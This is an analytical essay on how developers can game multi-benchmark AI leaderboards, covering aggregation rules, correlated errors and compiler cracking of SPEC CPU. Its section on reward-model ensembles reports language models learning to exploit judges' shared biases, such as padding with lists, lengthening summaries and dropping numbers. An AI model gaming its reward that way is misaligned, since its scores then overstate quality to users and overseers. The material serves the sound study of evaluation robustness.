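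Breadth also increases the resources needed to overtake a competitor. In the worked example without a shared trick, the most efficient mix of efforts that raises the average by one point uses 0.05 units of resources with one task and 0.45 with 90. However many tasks the battery has, the amount never exceeds 0.5, which is what a one-point general improvement requires. If developers value the next rank at more than that, they will keep competing, but mostly by making their models better in general. With a shared trick as effective as general effort, the limit falls to 0.25, and half of each gain comes from the trick.

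### How developers divide their investment

So far, the developer in the example has treated all the tasks in a battery alike, but real developers may find some kinds of work easier than others. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies a game in which each developer divides its investment among categories such as coding and mathematics to win as many comparisons with rival models as possible.

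Developers that are equally good at turning investment into ability can end up with similar models, but those with different strengths may specialize, even when a battery rewards every category equally. In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete in two categories, and each is four times as productive in its stronger category as in the other. In equilibrium, each invests only in its stronger category. The last bit of investment there just repays its cost, while the first bit in the weaker category would return only half its cost.

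Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with results from LM Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used eight categories and data from March 2024 to September 2026. After they adjusted for each developer's overall strength, 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed either above or below expectations in every quarter. For example, Cohere's models were persistently stronger in creative writing than expected from their overall strength.

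Developers also tended to catch up where they were behind. When a developer's gap to the best rival in a category was 10 points larger, its next release improved by 4.8 points more in that category. The estimate comes from 12 developers and adjusts for their usual performance in each category. Developers may be responding to the leaderboard by working on their weaknesses, as supporters of broad batteries would hope. But they might also find it easier to improve where they are weak, or hear about the same weaknesses from customers. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused the change. The data also can't show whether the new models became better at the work or only at winning votes.

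The gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one, averaged over the categories, shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. In the game Chen and colleagues describe, developers need less effort to overtake a rival when gaps are smaller, so they have more reason to prepare for the test even if the reward for a higher rank stays the same.

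## How many components a developer must target to reach the top

A developer that wants first place on a leaderboard only has to prepare for enough of the battery's components to overtake the current leader. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many that takes on two widely used collections of tests and found that the number depends heavily on the aggregation rule.

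### Training as bribery

Their method, which comes from the mathematical study of elections, treats each dataset in a battery as a voter and each model as a candidate. A dataset's vote is its ranking of the models by score. If a developer trains its model on a dataset's test items, that model moves up in the dataset's ranking and the other models keep their order. This is equivalent to bribing a voter to rank one candidate higher, which voting theorists call shift bribery.

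Gordienko and colleagues treat datasets as voters and assume that bribing a voter has a fixed price, however far the candidate moves up. A developer therefore has no reason to move its model only partway up a dataset's ranking, and only has to decide which datasets to target.

A leaderboard's robustness to a given model can be defined as the smallest number of datasets the developer must train the model on to bring it to the top, counting a tie for first place as success. This definition assumes that training raises the model's scores on those datasets and leaves its other scores and its rivals' scores unchanged.

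### The rule for the mean

Suppose a battery has m datasets and ranks models by their mean score. Let Δ be the gap between the leader's mean and the target model's mean. A mean is a sum divided by m, so the target must gain m × Δ points in total. Each dataset offers a maximum gain G, the difference between the score the model could reach after training and its present score. The developer does best to start with the dataset that offers the largest gain, then take the next largest, and so on. With the gains in that order, robustness is the smallest k for which:

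G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ

If the k datasets with the largest gains don't add enough to reach the top, no other set of k datasets will, because none can add more.

For example, suppose the leader averages 0.80 and the target averages 0.74 on a battery of 10 datasets. Two datasets offer a gain of 0.4 each, and the other eight offer 0.225 each. The target needs 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 points in total to catch up. One gain of 0.4 is not enough, but two add up to 0.8, so training on two datasets is sufficient.

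If the battery has 50 datasets in the same proportions, ten offer a gain of 0.4 and forty offer 0.225. The developer needs 3.0 points to reach the target. Seven of the larger gains add 2.8 and eight add 3.2, so the developer must train on eight datasets. The number rises from two to eight, but the share of the battery falls from 20% to 16%. In still larger batteries with these proportions, the share settles at about 15%, which is the gap of 0.06 divided by the gain of 0.4.

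Breadth helps here if each dataset takes separate work, since the developer has to prepare for four times as many. Uneven gains make targeting easier, because the developer can pick the datasets with the most room for improvement. If all 50 datasets offered the average gain of 0.26, the developer would need to target 12 instead of eight.

### Four rules on two leaderboards

Gordienko and colleagues compared the mean with three other aggregation rules. The median ranks models by their middle score. Pairwise majority puts a model first if, against each rival, it does at least as well on at least half of the datasets. Mean win rate is the share of rivals a model beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets.

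They applied the rules to MMLU, treating its 57 subjects as separate datasets and using HELM's scores for 22 models. They also applied them to 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, using scores for 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. They targeted each model in turn, giving it a perfect score on every dataset in its training.

| Aggregation rule | MMLU: median number of subjects needed | MMLU: models needing at most five | BIG-Bench Hard: median number of tasks needed | BIG-Bench Hard: models needing at most five |
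|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 14% | 13 (54%) | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9% | 12 (50%) | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 5% | 12 (50%) | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 5% | 22 (92%) | 0.49% |

The small percentages for MMLU represent very few models. Five percent of 22 is one model, the leader, which needs no extra training. So with five subjects, no other model could reach the top under pairwise majority or mean win rate, while two others could under the mean.

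The two leaderboards list very different models, so the mean's 28% and 54% don't show that the smaller collection is safer. Most of the 4,507 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are variants that people have uploaded, and a typical one may be far behind the leader. However, the medians hardly changed when Gordienko and colleagues kept only the best model from each of 718 accounts.

If models are ranked by median score or pairwise majority, a developer needs to target at most about half the datasets to reach first place. A perfect score on 12 of 24 tasks gives a model at least a tie with every rival on half the tasks, which is enough under pairwise majority. It also raises the model's median to the maximum under the convention the researchers use. Even a model that had previously only guessed could reach first place by doing this.

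A developer must target more tasks to lead on mean win rate than on mean score, because doing extremely well on some tasks can't make up for neglecting others. Suppose the leader scores 0.75 on each of 24 tasks and the developer's model scores a typical 0.50 on any task it neglects. Under the mean, a perfect score beats the leader by 0.25 and offsets one neglected task, so perfect scores on 12 tasks are enough to match the leader. Now suppose that on each task the leader beats 95% of its rivals and a typical model beats 50%. First place on a task puts the developer's model only 5 percentage points ahead of the leader, while each neglected task leaves it 45 points behind, so it needs first place on 22 tasks to catch up.

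### Models that are already close

The medians describe typical models, whose developers have little hope of first place. Among the quarter of models with the highest mean scores, the median number of MMLU subjects needed was only 6.5 when models were ranked by mean score, compared with 21 when they were ranked by mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding figures were 9 and 18 tasks. Large models also needed fewer tasks than small ones, mainly because they start closer to the top. Under mean-score ranking, the median was 8 tasks for models with more than 40 billion parameters and 16 for those with 3 billion or fewer.

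The same arithmetic applies to HELM Capabilities, a five-scenario leaderboard that Stanford CRFM launched in March 2025 and that ranks models by mean score. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 0.679, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed with 0.674. Their summed scores differed by 5 × 0.005 = 0.025, so Claude could have tied Gemini by improving 2.5 percentage points on a single scenario.

The models in tenth place could also, in principle, have matched the leader by improving on one scenario. With a mean of 0.609, a model needs 0.35 more points in total. Its average distance from a perfect score is 0.391, so at least one scenario must have that much room for improvement. A perfect score on competition mathematics was not realistic for those models, but five components give little protection when the leading models have similar scores. Gaps have tended to shrink, as Raman and colleagues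 found on LM Arena, and a developer can close a smaller gap by targeting fewer datasets.

### Why computational difficulty protects so little

Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of datasets to target is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. This gives real leaderboards little protection, because NP-hardness describes the worst case and real leaderboards are small. Twenty-four tasks can form about 17 million sets, few enough for a computer to check one by one. MMLU's 57 subjects form far too many for that, but standard optimization software still found the exact answers. The full analysis, covering every model and all four rules on both leaderboards, took at most two hours on a laptop.

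A developer can also manage without the exact answer. When all datasets take the same resources to target, a fast approximate method finds a set no larger than 1.5 times the minimum, plus one. If the minimum is ten datasets, the method finds a set of at most 16. Under the same condition, if models are ranked by mean score, sorting the datasets by gain gives the exact answer. The developer needs to know how its rivals scored on each dataset, but leaderboards usually publish this.

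### If training works less well than assumed

Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score after training is a generous assumption, and point out that leaked test data may improve a model only partly and make it worse at other tasks. In the earlier example, if training achieved half of each possible gain, the developer would need to target four of the 10 datasets instead of two, and 19 of the 50 instead of eight.

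Side effects could matter even more, especially in a broad battery. Suppose that training on one dataset lowers the score by 0.01 on every dataset the developer leaves out. In a battery of 10 datasets, training on two is still enough. In a battery of 50, training on the first dataset adds 0.4 points there but removes 49 × 0.01 = 0.49 points elsewhere, so the model's mean falls. The developer would have to train on 32 datasets to catch the leader, which would leave only 18 with lowered scores.

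Training for one benchmark can plausibly lower scores on others. When Shibaev and colleagues trained models on one kind of programming task, scores on other programming tasks fell more often than they rose. A developer may be able to limit this damage by mixing in general training data, and would in any case test for it before releasing a model. A broad battery still offers protection when narrow training does harm, because it records more of the harm.

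Other assumptions make a leaderboard look safer than it is. Gordienko and colleagues treat training on each dataset as separate, but all 57 subjects in MMLU use the same multiple-choice format, so a developer can practice for all of them at once, as in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment. Datasets also overlap, so training on one may raise the scores on several others. The figure of 44.5 subjects under mean win rate therefore doesn't show how many separate projects a developer would need.

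Counting datasets also ignores how much a model has to improve on each, which makes mean win rate look harder to game than it is. In the example with 24 tasks, the mean required raising 12 scores from 0.50 to a perfect 1.00, a total gain of 6 points. If the best existing score on every task is 0.80, the model can take first place on a task under mean win rate by rising from 0.50 to just above 0.80, so 22 first places require a total gain of about 6.6 points. The developer has to work on nearly twice as many tasks, but the total improvement needed is only a tenth larger. Gordienko and colleagues leave a limit on the size of the gains to future work.

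The result may still favor mean win rate where each dataset takes a lot of separate work to target. As a check, the researchers assumed that the effort of targeting a subject is proportional to its number of test items. A typical model then had to target subjects containing 60% of MMLU's items under mean win rate, but only 16% under the mean. They caution that the number of items does not measure the effort training takes.

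### How adding a model can change the winner

Mean win rate is weaker than the mean in one respect, because a model's result depends on which other models are on the list. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks and three models, A, B and C, to which a fourth model, D, is then added.

| Tasks | Order with three models | Order after D joins |
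|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5 to 7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8 and 9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B tie for the lead with ten wins each. A beats B on six tasks and C on four, while B beats A on three and C on seven. When D is added, B beats it on all nine tasks but A beats it on only six. B now leads with 19 wins to A's 16, even though the results among A, B and C haven't changed on any task.

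B's developer could therefore also game the ranking by submitting D itself to collect easy wins that A can't match. This would work best on a leaderboard that accepts almost any model, and less well on one whose organizers choose which models to test. Robustness as Gordienko and colleagues define it doesn't measure this, because their definition keeps the list of rivals fixed.

Pairwise majority avoids the problem for any two models, since their comparison doesn't involve other models. But it may fail to produce a ranking. In the three-model example, A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so no ranking fits all three results. Each of the two leaderboards that Gordienko and colleagues studied still had a clear top model, which won more tasks than it lost against every other model.

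These difficulties are related to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Applied to benchmarks with at least three models and three tasks, it shows that no rule using only the models' order on each task can always produce a ranking that respects unanimous results, prevents any single task from determining the whole ranking, and keeps the order of two models independent of the other models' results. The theorem assumes that any combination of task rankings could occur. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) argues that real metrics follow systematic patterns, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It draws on a 1966 result by Amartya Sen, which gives a condition under which majority comparisons form a consistent ranking.

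### Why HELM changed its rule

HELM has used both rules. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) explains that its scenarios had different metrics, such as exact match for some questions and BLEU for translation. An average of these scores has no clear meaning, but beating a rival means the same thing on every scenario, so HELM Lite used mean win rate. The paper acknowledges that nobody can interpret a mean win rate without knowing which models are in the comparison.

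Stanford CRFM switched to the mean score for HELM Capabilities in 2025. To average all five scenarios, it converted the one with a 1-to-10 scale to a 0-to-1 scale. It switched because the earlier score depended on which models were being compared, and because tiny differences in scores can reverse ranks. If ten models score between 0.70 and 0.71 on a task, a gain of 0.01 can lift one of them past the other nine. Under the mean, the same gain adds only 0.01 to the model's score on that task. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic*, released in December 2025, also reports mean scores.

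The new rule is easier to understand, and a model's score no longer changes when someone adds a competitor. But it lets a developer make up for several mediocre results with one outstanding one. On HELM Capabilities, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first mainly because of its score on Omni-MATH, a test of competition mathematics, while other models were best on the other four scenarios. There is no suggestion that Google targeted that test, but the ranking would look the same if it had. Gordienko and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers consider robustness to targeting along with the reasons for HELM's switch. In this case the choice of rule may matter less than the number of scenarios, since a developer would have only five to target even if the rule forced it to target them all.

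### Diverse batteries have less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also found that the more the tasks in a battery disagree about which models are best, the more the battery's overall ranking depends on details that shouldn't matter. They measured this disagreement, or diversity, on a scale from 0, where every task ranks the models identically, to 1, where the rankings look random.

For batteries that use the mean, the irrelevant detail was random noise in the answer key. If an evaluator replaces half of a task's correct answers with random ones, every model's expected score moves halfway toward chance. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the differences shrink by half, so the task has half as much influence on the mean. Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of noise levels across tasks that would change the overall ranking most.

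On GLUE, with a diversity of 0.16, the worst mixture found reversed the order of 11% of all model pairs. On an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with six benchmarks and a diversity of 0.82, the worst mixture reversed 54%. Across the batteries that use the mean, the correlation between diversity and this kind of instability was 0.96.

They tested batteries that use mean win rate by adding weaker models to a list of the top fifth of models. The correlation was lower, at 0.61, perhaps because they had to estimate some missing scores. On more than half of these batteries, adding the weaker models could move at least one top model at least halfway through the top group's ranking.

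The tests measure the worst case, with noise that could leave as little as about 1% of a task's answers intact. Ordinary changes to a battery would do less damage. When at least half of the answers had to stay intact, the worst mixture reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. That leaderboard may also exaggerate the effect of diversity, because Zhang and Hardt used only its top 100 models. Models that close in ability are likely to change places from task to task, which raises both measures.

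When a ranking is unstable, a developer may be able to gain several places through a modest change on a few influential tasks, and first place may reflect the choice of weights or competing models as much as the quality of the model. An evaluator could get a perfectly stable ranking by copying a single task many times, as Zhang and Hardt point out, but the resulting battery would measure only what that one task measures.

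## Why many benchmarks can amount to few independent measures

A battery that repeated one task fifty times would be no broader than a single benchmark. The benchmarks in real batteries overlap in less obvious ways. Two benchmarks may contain different questions but share an answer format, take their text from the same websites, run on the same test software or use the same AI model to grade answers. Anything that distorts one score is then likely to distort the other. A battery's effective breadth is the number of independent measures it amounts to after allowing for this overlap.

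### How correlated errors reduce breadth

Each benchmark score can be split into the part that reflects general capability and an error, which is everything else. The error includes luck, skills that matter only for that task, and any points the developer gained by preparing for the test. Averaging many scores helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If n components have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair of errors correlates at ρ, the error of the average has this variance:

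σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. A battery with correlated errors is therefore as noisy as a smaller battery with independent ones, and the size of that smaller battery is the effective breadth:

effective breadth = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing many people from one neighborhood gives less information than interviewing the same number from all over the country.

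| Components | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Effective breadth cannot exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.2, a battery of any size is equivalent to at most five independent components. Making the errors less correlated helps more than adding components. Ten components with a correlation of 0.1 have a greater effective breadth (5.3) than 500 components with a correlation of 0.2.

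### Shared ability and shared error

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate because the benchmarks draw on the same ability. Improving that ability raises all the scores and also helps with other tasks, which supports the argument for breadth. Scores can also correlate because the benchmarks share an error. This undermines the argument, because one adjustment can then raise many scores without making the model better, like the shared trick in the investment example.

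Scores alone don't show whether benchmarks correlate because they measure the same ability or because they share errors. Zhu's twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average. If ability accounts for 79% of the variance in each benchmark's scores and independent errors account for the other 21%, the effective breadth is the full 12. But the scores would also correlate at 0.79 if ability accounted for 40% of the variance, an error common to all twelve benchmarks for 39%, and independent errors for 21%. The errors would then correlate at 39/60, or 0.65, and the effective breadth would be about 1.5.

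In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved a general version of this for panels of AI judges that score the same answers. Only outside evidence or further assumptions can show whether what the judges' scores have in common is true quality or a shared mistake, because the scores would be identical either way. Agreement among the judges is no reassurance, since disagreement reveals only the errors they don't share.

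A shared error also makes it much easier to reach the top of a leaderboard. Under the rule Gordienko and colleagues derived for the mean, a developer in the earlier example had to target eight of 50 datasets to close a gap of 0.06. A single adjustment that added 0.06 to every score would also close the gap, however many datasets the battery had.

### Formats and graders

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how test design affects correlations. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or refusal of harmful requests. They used 48 of the benchmarks in the main analysis. If the labels are accurate, benchmarks of the same concept should rank models more similarly than benchmarks of different concepts.

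Researchers compared how much sharing a concept (reasoning, comprehension or refusal) and sharing a scoring format affected the similarity of benchmarks' model rankings. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that an AI model grades. Sharing either made rankings more similar, but format was about twice as strong a predictor, with a coefficient of 0.28 against 0.14. When the researchers distinguished only between AI grading and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity.

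Benchmarks of social bias showed a similar pattern. A model's ranking for gender bias on one benchmark agreed better with its ranking for racial bias on the same benchmark than with its ranking for gender bias on another.

Some of this overlap may be real skill. A model that writes clear long answers may do well on every benchmark with free-form answers, and users benefit from that skill. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general dimension that most scores share. Their results show that benchmark design creates a lot of overlap, but not how much of it a developer could exploit.

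A benchmark can also add less breadth to a battery than its name suggests. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, and often the only one that companies report for a new commercial model. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings of models by accuracy on BBQ resemble rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks, so BBQ partly duplicates the reasoning tests already in a battery.

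### Narrow slices of a capability

A large set of test items on one subject may still cover only a small part of it. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that takes a task described in ordinary words and finds the closest matches among about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark collections. In searches for items about writing a function, an AI judge rated 87% of the results as relevant for Python, 29% for Java and 10% for Go, another widely used language. In searches for story-writing tasks, it rated 76% of the results as relevant for fantasy and 52% for historical fiction.

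A high programming score may therefore mostly reflect skill in Python. That matters less if the skill carries over to other languages, as Epoch AI's results on MirrorCode suggest it often does. But a battery with almost no Go tasks can't show whether a particular model's skill carries over to Go.

Diddee and colleagues also checked whether models rank the same way on different items about the same subject, comparing eight models' results on established benchmarks and on relevant items from elsewhere. The rankings agreed in some cases and nearly reversed in others. Models at the top of a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge could rank near the bottom on items about Hinduism from HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues. The causes they identified for such disagreements include different scoring rules, different ideas of what the skill involves, and a shift from recalling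 facts to applying them.

The result comes from only eight models, and small sets of items give noisy rankings. Still, it shows that a low correlation between two components does not prove that a battery is usefully broad. The components may rank models differently because they test different abilities, or because one rewards familiarity with an unusual format.

Uneven coverage can distort a single benchmark's score as well. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) used models' predictions to group similar questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed questions that closely resembled others, cutting more from the benchmarks on which performance was most uneven. Accuracy hardly changed on balanced benchmarks such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research.

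### Reproducing a battery from a fraction of its items

Researchers have measured redundancy by checking how much of a test they can remove without changing its results. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues estimated models' scores on all 14,000 or so MMLU questions from only 100 of them, with an average error of about two percentage points. They grouped questions that previously tested models tended to get right or wrong together, then kept one question from each group and weighted it by the group's size. They also made small versions of HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2025, Kipnis and colleagues introduced metabench, a sparse benchmark of reasoning and knowledge.

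The other 13,900 questions still protect against memorization, though hardly at all against practice with the multiple-choice format. A developer who trained a model on the 100 questions could get a perfect score on the small test, but those questions would directly raise the full MMLU score by at most 0.7 points. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that grouping questions by past results can fail for a model that specializes in one field, because its pattern of right and wrong answers may differ from those of earlier models.

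Sha and Zhao looked at redundancy between whole benchmarks as well as between items. Their measure, effective dimensionality, is 1 when a single pattern explains all the differences between models and equals the number of patterns when several explain equal shares. The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard's second version had an effective dimensionality of 1.7. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ranked 4,576 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. A well-chosen four of the six benchmarks nearly reproduced the full ranking (Kendall's τ of 0.943), though a poor choice of four reduced the agreement to 0.764.

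This number differs from effective breadth. It describes the scores, so it counts shared ability as redundancy. It also uses a different formula, which gives n / (1 + (n − 1)r²) for n equally variable components that all correlate at r. Fifty components with a correlation of 0.2 come to 17 by this measure, compared with 4.6 by the formula for averages. The number also depends on which models are included. In Sha and Zhao's analysis, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among stronger ones, then rose to 2.52 among the very best.

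The number of categories in a benchmark was a poor guide to its breadth. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools, lists 20 categories, but they formed only seven groups with similar results. Simple tasks in Python, Java and JavaScript counted as three categories but effectively tested one skill. In BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, 100 tasks that all used one software library were almost as varied as 100 tasks from seven libraries (18 versus 19 on Sha and Zhao's measure). Choosing the 100 tasks with the most similar results reduced the figure to about 10. Breadth depended on whether different models failed on different tasks, which was hard to predict from the topic labels.

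Even a benchmark that looks redundant can determine which model ranks first. Removing MMLU-Pro barely changed the leaderboard's effective dimensionality, and the new ranking mostly agreed with the old one, but the leading model fell to fourth place.

Some developers now remove overlapping benchmarks from their own batteries. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a language model, describes keeping one benchmark from each group that correlated above 0.6, which helped to reduce a pool of 44 candidates to 23. This saves computing power, but benchmarks can correlate because of shared ability or shared error, and the rule treats both cases the same way. Suppose a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark and a free-answer one agree closely. Removing either one also removes the comparison that would expose a developer who later optimized only for multiple choice.

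### Optimizing against several judges at once

None of these studies optimized a model against a battery. The closest controlled tests come from research on reward models, which learn from people's preferences to predict which of two answers a person would like better. Developers train language models to get high scores from these reward models. With enough of this training, a language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. An obvious remedy is to use several reward models, just as a battery uses several benchmarks.

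Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this using a large reward model as the true judge. They trained five small reward models to imitate it, using the same data but different random starting points. In some experiments, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to resemble human disagreement. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the five models together chose the best.

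With the noisy labels, choosing answers by their average score still led to worse answers once the search became intense. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, prevented this. When the researchers instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, these rules reduced the problem but did not prevent it without a small penalty for moving too far from the original model.

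Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using real human preferences. They compared groups of five reward models that were pretrained separately with groups that shared pretraining and differed only in their final training. In one test on summaries, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to choose it, 87.3% with five that shared pretraining, and 90.0% with five pretrained separately. The separately pretrained group was therefore harder to exploit, even though its members' pretraining differed only in the random seed.

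But all five judges shared some errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training against the five judges, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. When the goal was quality, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, they became very short and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few mistakes. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help, because every judge rewarded the same habits. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as the number of judges grows, their independent errors cancel, and training converges on whatever gets the highest biased average score.

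Judges from different companies also make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items each labeled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

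In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested how well panels of judges choose among many answers, using problems whose answers could be checked objectively. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 math word problems from GSM8K, and five judges scored them. The researchers formed all 31 possible panels, from single judges to the full five, to separate the effect of a panel's size from that of its members. They used 120 problems that had played no part in setting up the methods to compare six ways of choosing the best answer, including the mean score, the lowest score, a penalty for disagreement, and weights that accounted for correlations between judges.

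With five judges and 32 answers, taking the plain mean of the scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. The other rules ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%, and chance could explain all of their differences from the mean. Using five judges instead of one improved the result by 2.8 percentage points on average and reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answer. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer to choose, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

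This result is compatible with the success of cautious rules in 2023. Coste and colleagues searched through far more answers and deliberately added wrong labels, which gave the rules more errors to prevent. Afrin and Shihab used a single task and a weak model that solved about 3% of problems per attempt, so a modest advantage for one rule could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that a more sophisticated aggregation rule is no substitute for more independent judges.

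Afrin and Shihab also derived a limit on how much picking the highest-scoring candidate can inflate its score. If the errors in the average score follow a bell curve with variance v, the highest score among K candidates overstates that candidate's quality by at most √(2v × ln K) on average, apart from any constant bias. For example, suppose each benchmark's error has a standard deviation of 5 points and a developer releases the highest-scoring of 32 versions of a model. The limit is 13 points for a single benchmark, 1.9 for the average of 50 benchmarks with independent errors, and 6.1 for the average of 50 whose errors correlate at 0.2.

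### From judges to benchmarks

The same arithmetic of correlated errors applies to benchmarks and judges, but the size of the correlation may differ. All the judges in a panel look at the same answer, so one long, confident list can get a high score from every one of them. The components of a battery contain different tasks, so a trick has to work on each of them to raise every score. Grading mathematics against an answer key also doesn't depend on the length of the answer. Errors may therefore be less correlated in a varied battery than among Kohli's nine judges, so the judges' correlation of 0.39 shouldn't be used as an estimate for benchmarks. The results for judges apply most directly to batteries in which one AI model, or several similar ones, grade many of the components.

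Developers can also apply more pressure than these experiments did. Choosing among 1,000 versions instead of 32 raises the limit on overstatement by only about 40%, but developers can also train on material that resembles the tests. Such training can produce much larger errors than those among models that weren't prepared for the tests, and the formula for search doesn't cover it.

To estimate how correlated the errors in a real battery are, an evaluator needs a measure of capability that doesn't share them. A partial solution is to test the same ability in several ways. Psychologists have used this approach since the 1950s, and Desai and colleagues adapted it. For example, a battery could ask equivalent mathematics questions as multiple choice, as free-response questions graded against a key, and as written explanations graded by a person. If a new model improves only on the multiple-choice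 version, practice with the format is a likely cause. Testing this way takes more work than adding three more multiple-choice benchmarks on new subjects, but it may add more effective breadth.

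## What happened to batteries that developers competed on

Processor makers have competed on a broad battery, SPEC CPU, since 1989. It measures how fast a computer runs a collection of real programs, such as compilers, databases and weather simulations. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry group in which rival manufacturers design the tests together, publishes it. Two AI batteries, MTEB and the Open LLM Leaderboard, are much newer. In all three cases, developers worked on particular components of the battery, and the organizers changed the battery or its rules.

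### The 1/N rule

SPEC distributes its programs as source code, which a compiler translates into instructions for the processor. Manufacturers choose the compiler, and some write their own, so a score reflects both the hardware and the compiler. A better compiler usually makes customers' programs faster too. But a compiler can contain an optimization that speeds up one SPEC program and hardly anything else. Engineers call using such an optimization "cracking" the benchmark.

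For each program, SPEC calculates how much faster the tested computer is than an old reference machine. The total score is the geometric mean of these ratios:

score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N)^(1/N)

If an optimization makes one program in a suite of N run s times as fast, the overall score rises by a factor of s^(1/N). Doubling the speed of one program raises the score by 7.2% in a suite of 10, 5.1% in a suite of 14 and 1.3% in a suite of 52. Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU*, call this the 1/N rule and give it as one of their reasons for expanding from 43 benchmarks in the 2017 version to 52 in the version that SPEC (2026) released in May. They expect the extra programs to discourage narrow tuning by giving engineers more separate problems to solve.

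The total of 52 benchmarks makes the dilution look stronger than it is, because SPEC divides them into four suites with separate scores and never combines them into one. Two suites consist mainly of whole-number calculations and two of calculations with fractions. Within each pair, one suite measures how quickly a computer finishes a task and the other how much work it does when running many copies at once. The 2017 suites had 10 or 13 programs each, and the 2026 suites have 12 to 14. The whole-number suite for many copies grew from 10 programs to 14, but its counterpart for fractions shrank from 13 to 12. SPEC (2026) also counts only 38 applications behind the 52 benchmarks, because 14 applications appear in two suites, so a trick that works on one of those 14 can raise two scores.

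Speed also has no upper limit. A compiler can make a program nine times as fast, whereas an AI model that already scores 80% on an exam can gain at most 20 points. Optimizing for one program can therefore raise the overall score considerably, even after the gain is averaged over the whole suite.

### Four cases of cracking

The table shows four documented cases. The 25% for matrix300 and the speedups for eqntott and xalancbmk follow from the formula above, and the other figures come from published accounts.

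| Period | Programs in the suite | Program cracked | Speedup of that program | Rise in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10 | matrix300 | more than 9 times | about 25% |
| 1995 | 6 | eqntott | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 15% to 18% |
| By 2003 | 14 | art and swim | 7.1 and 4.6 times | about 28% |
| 2022 to 2023 | 10 | xalancbmk | about 2.4 times | up to about 9% |

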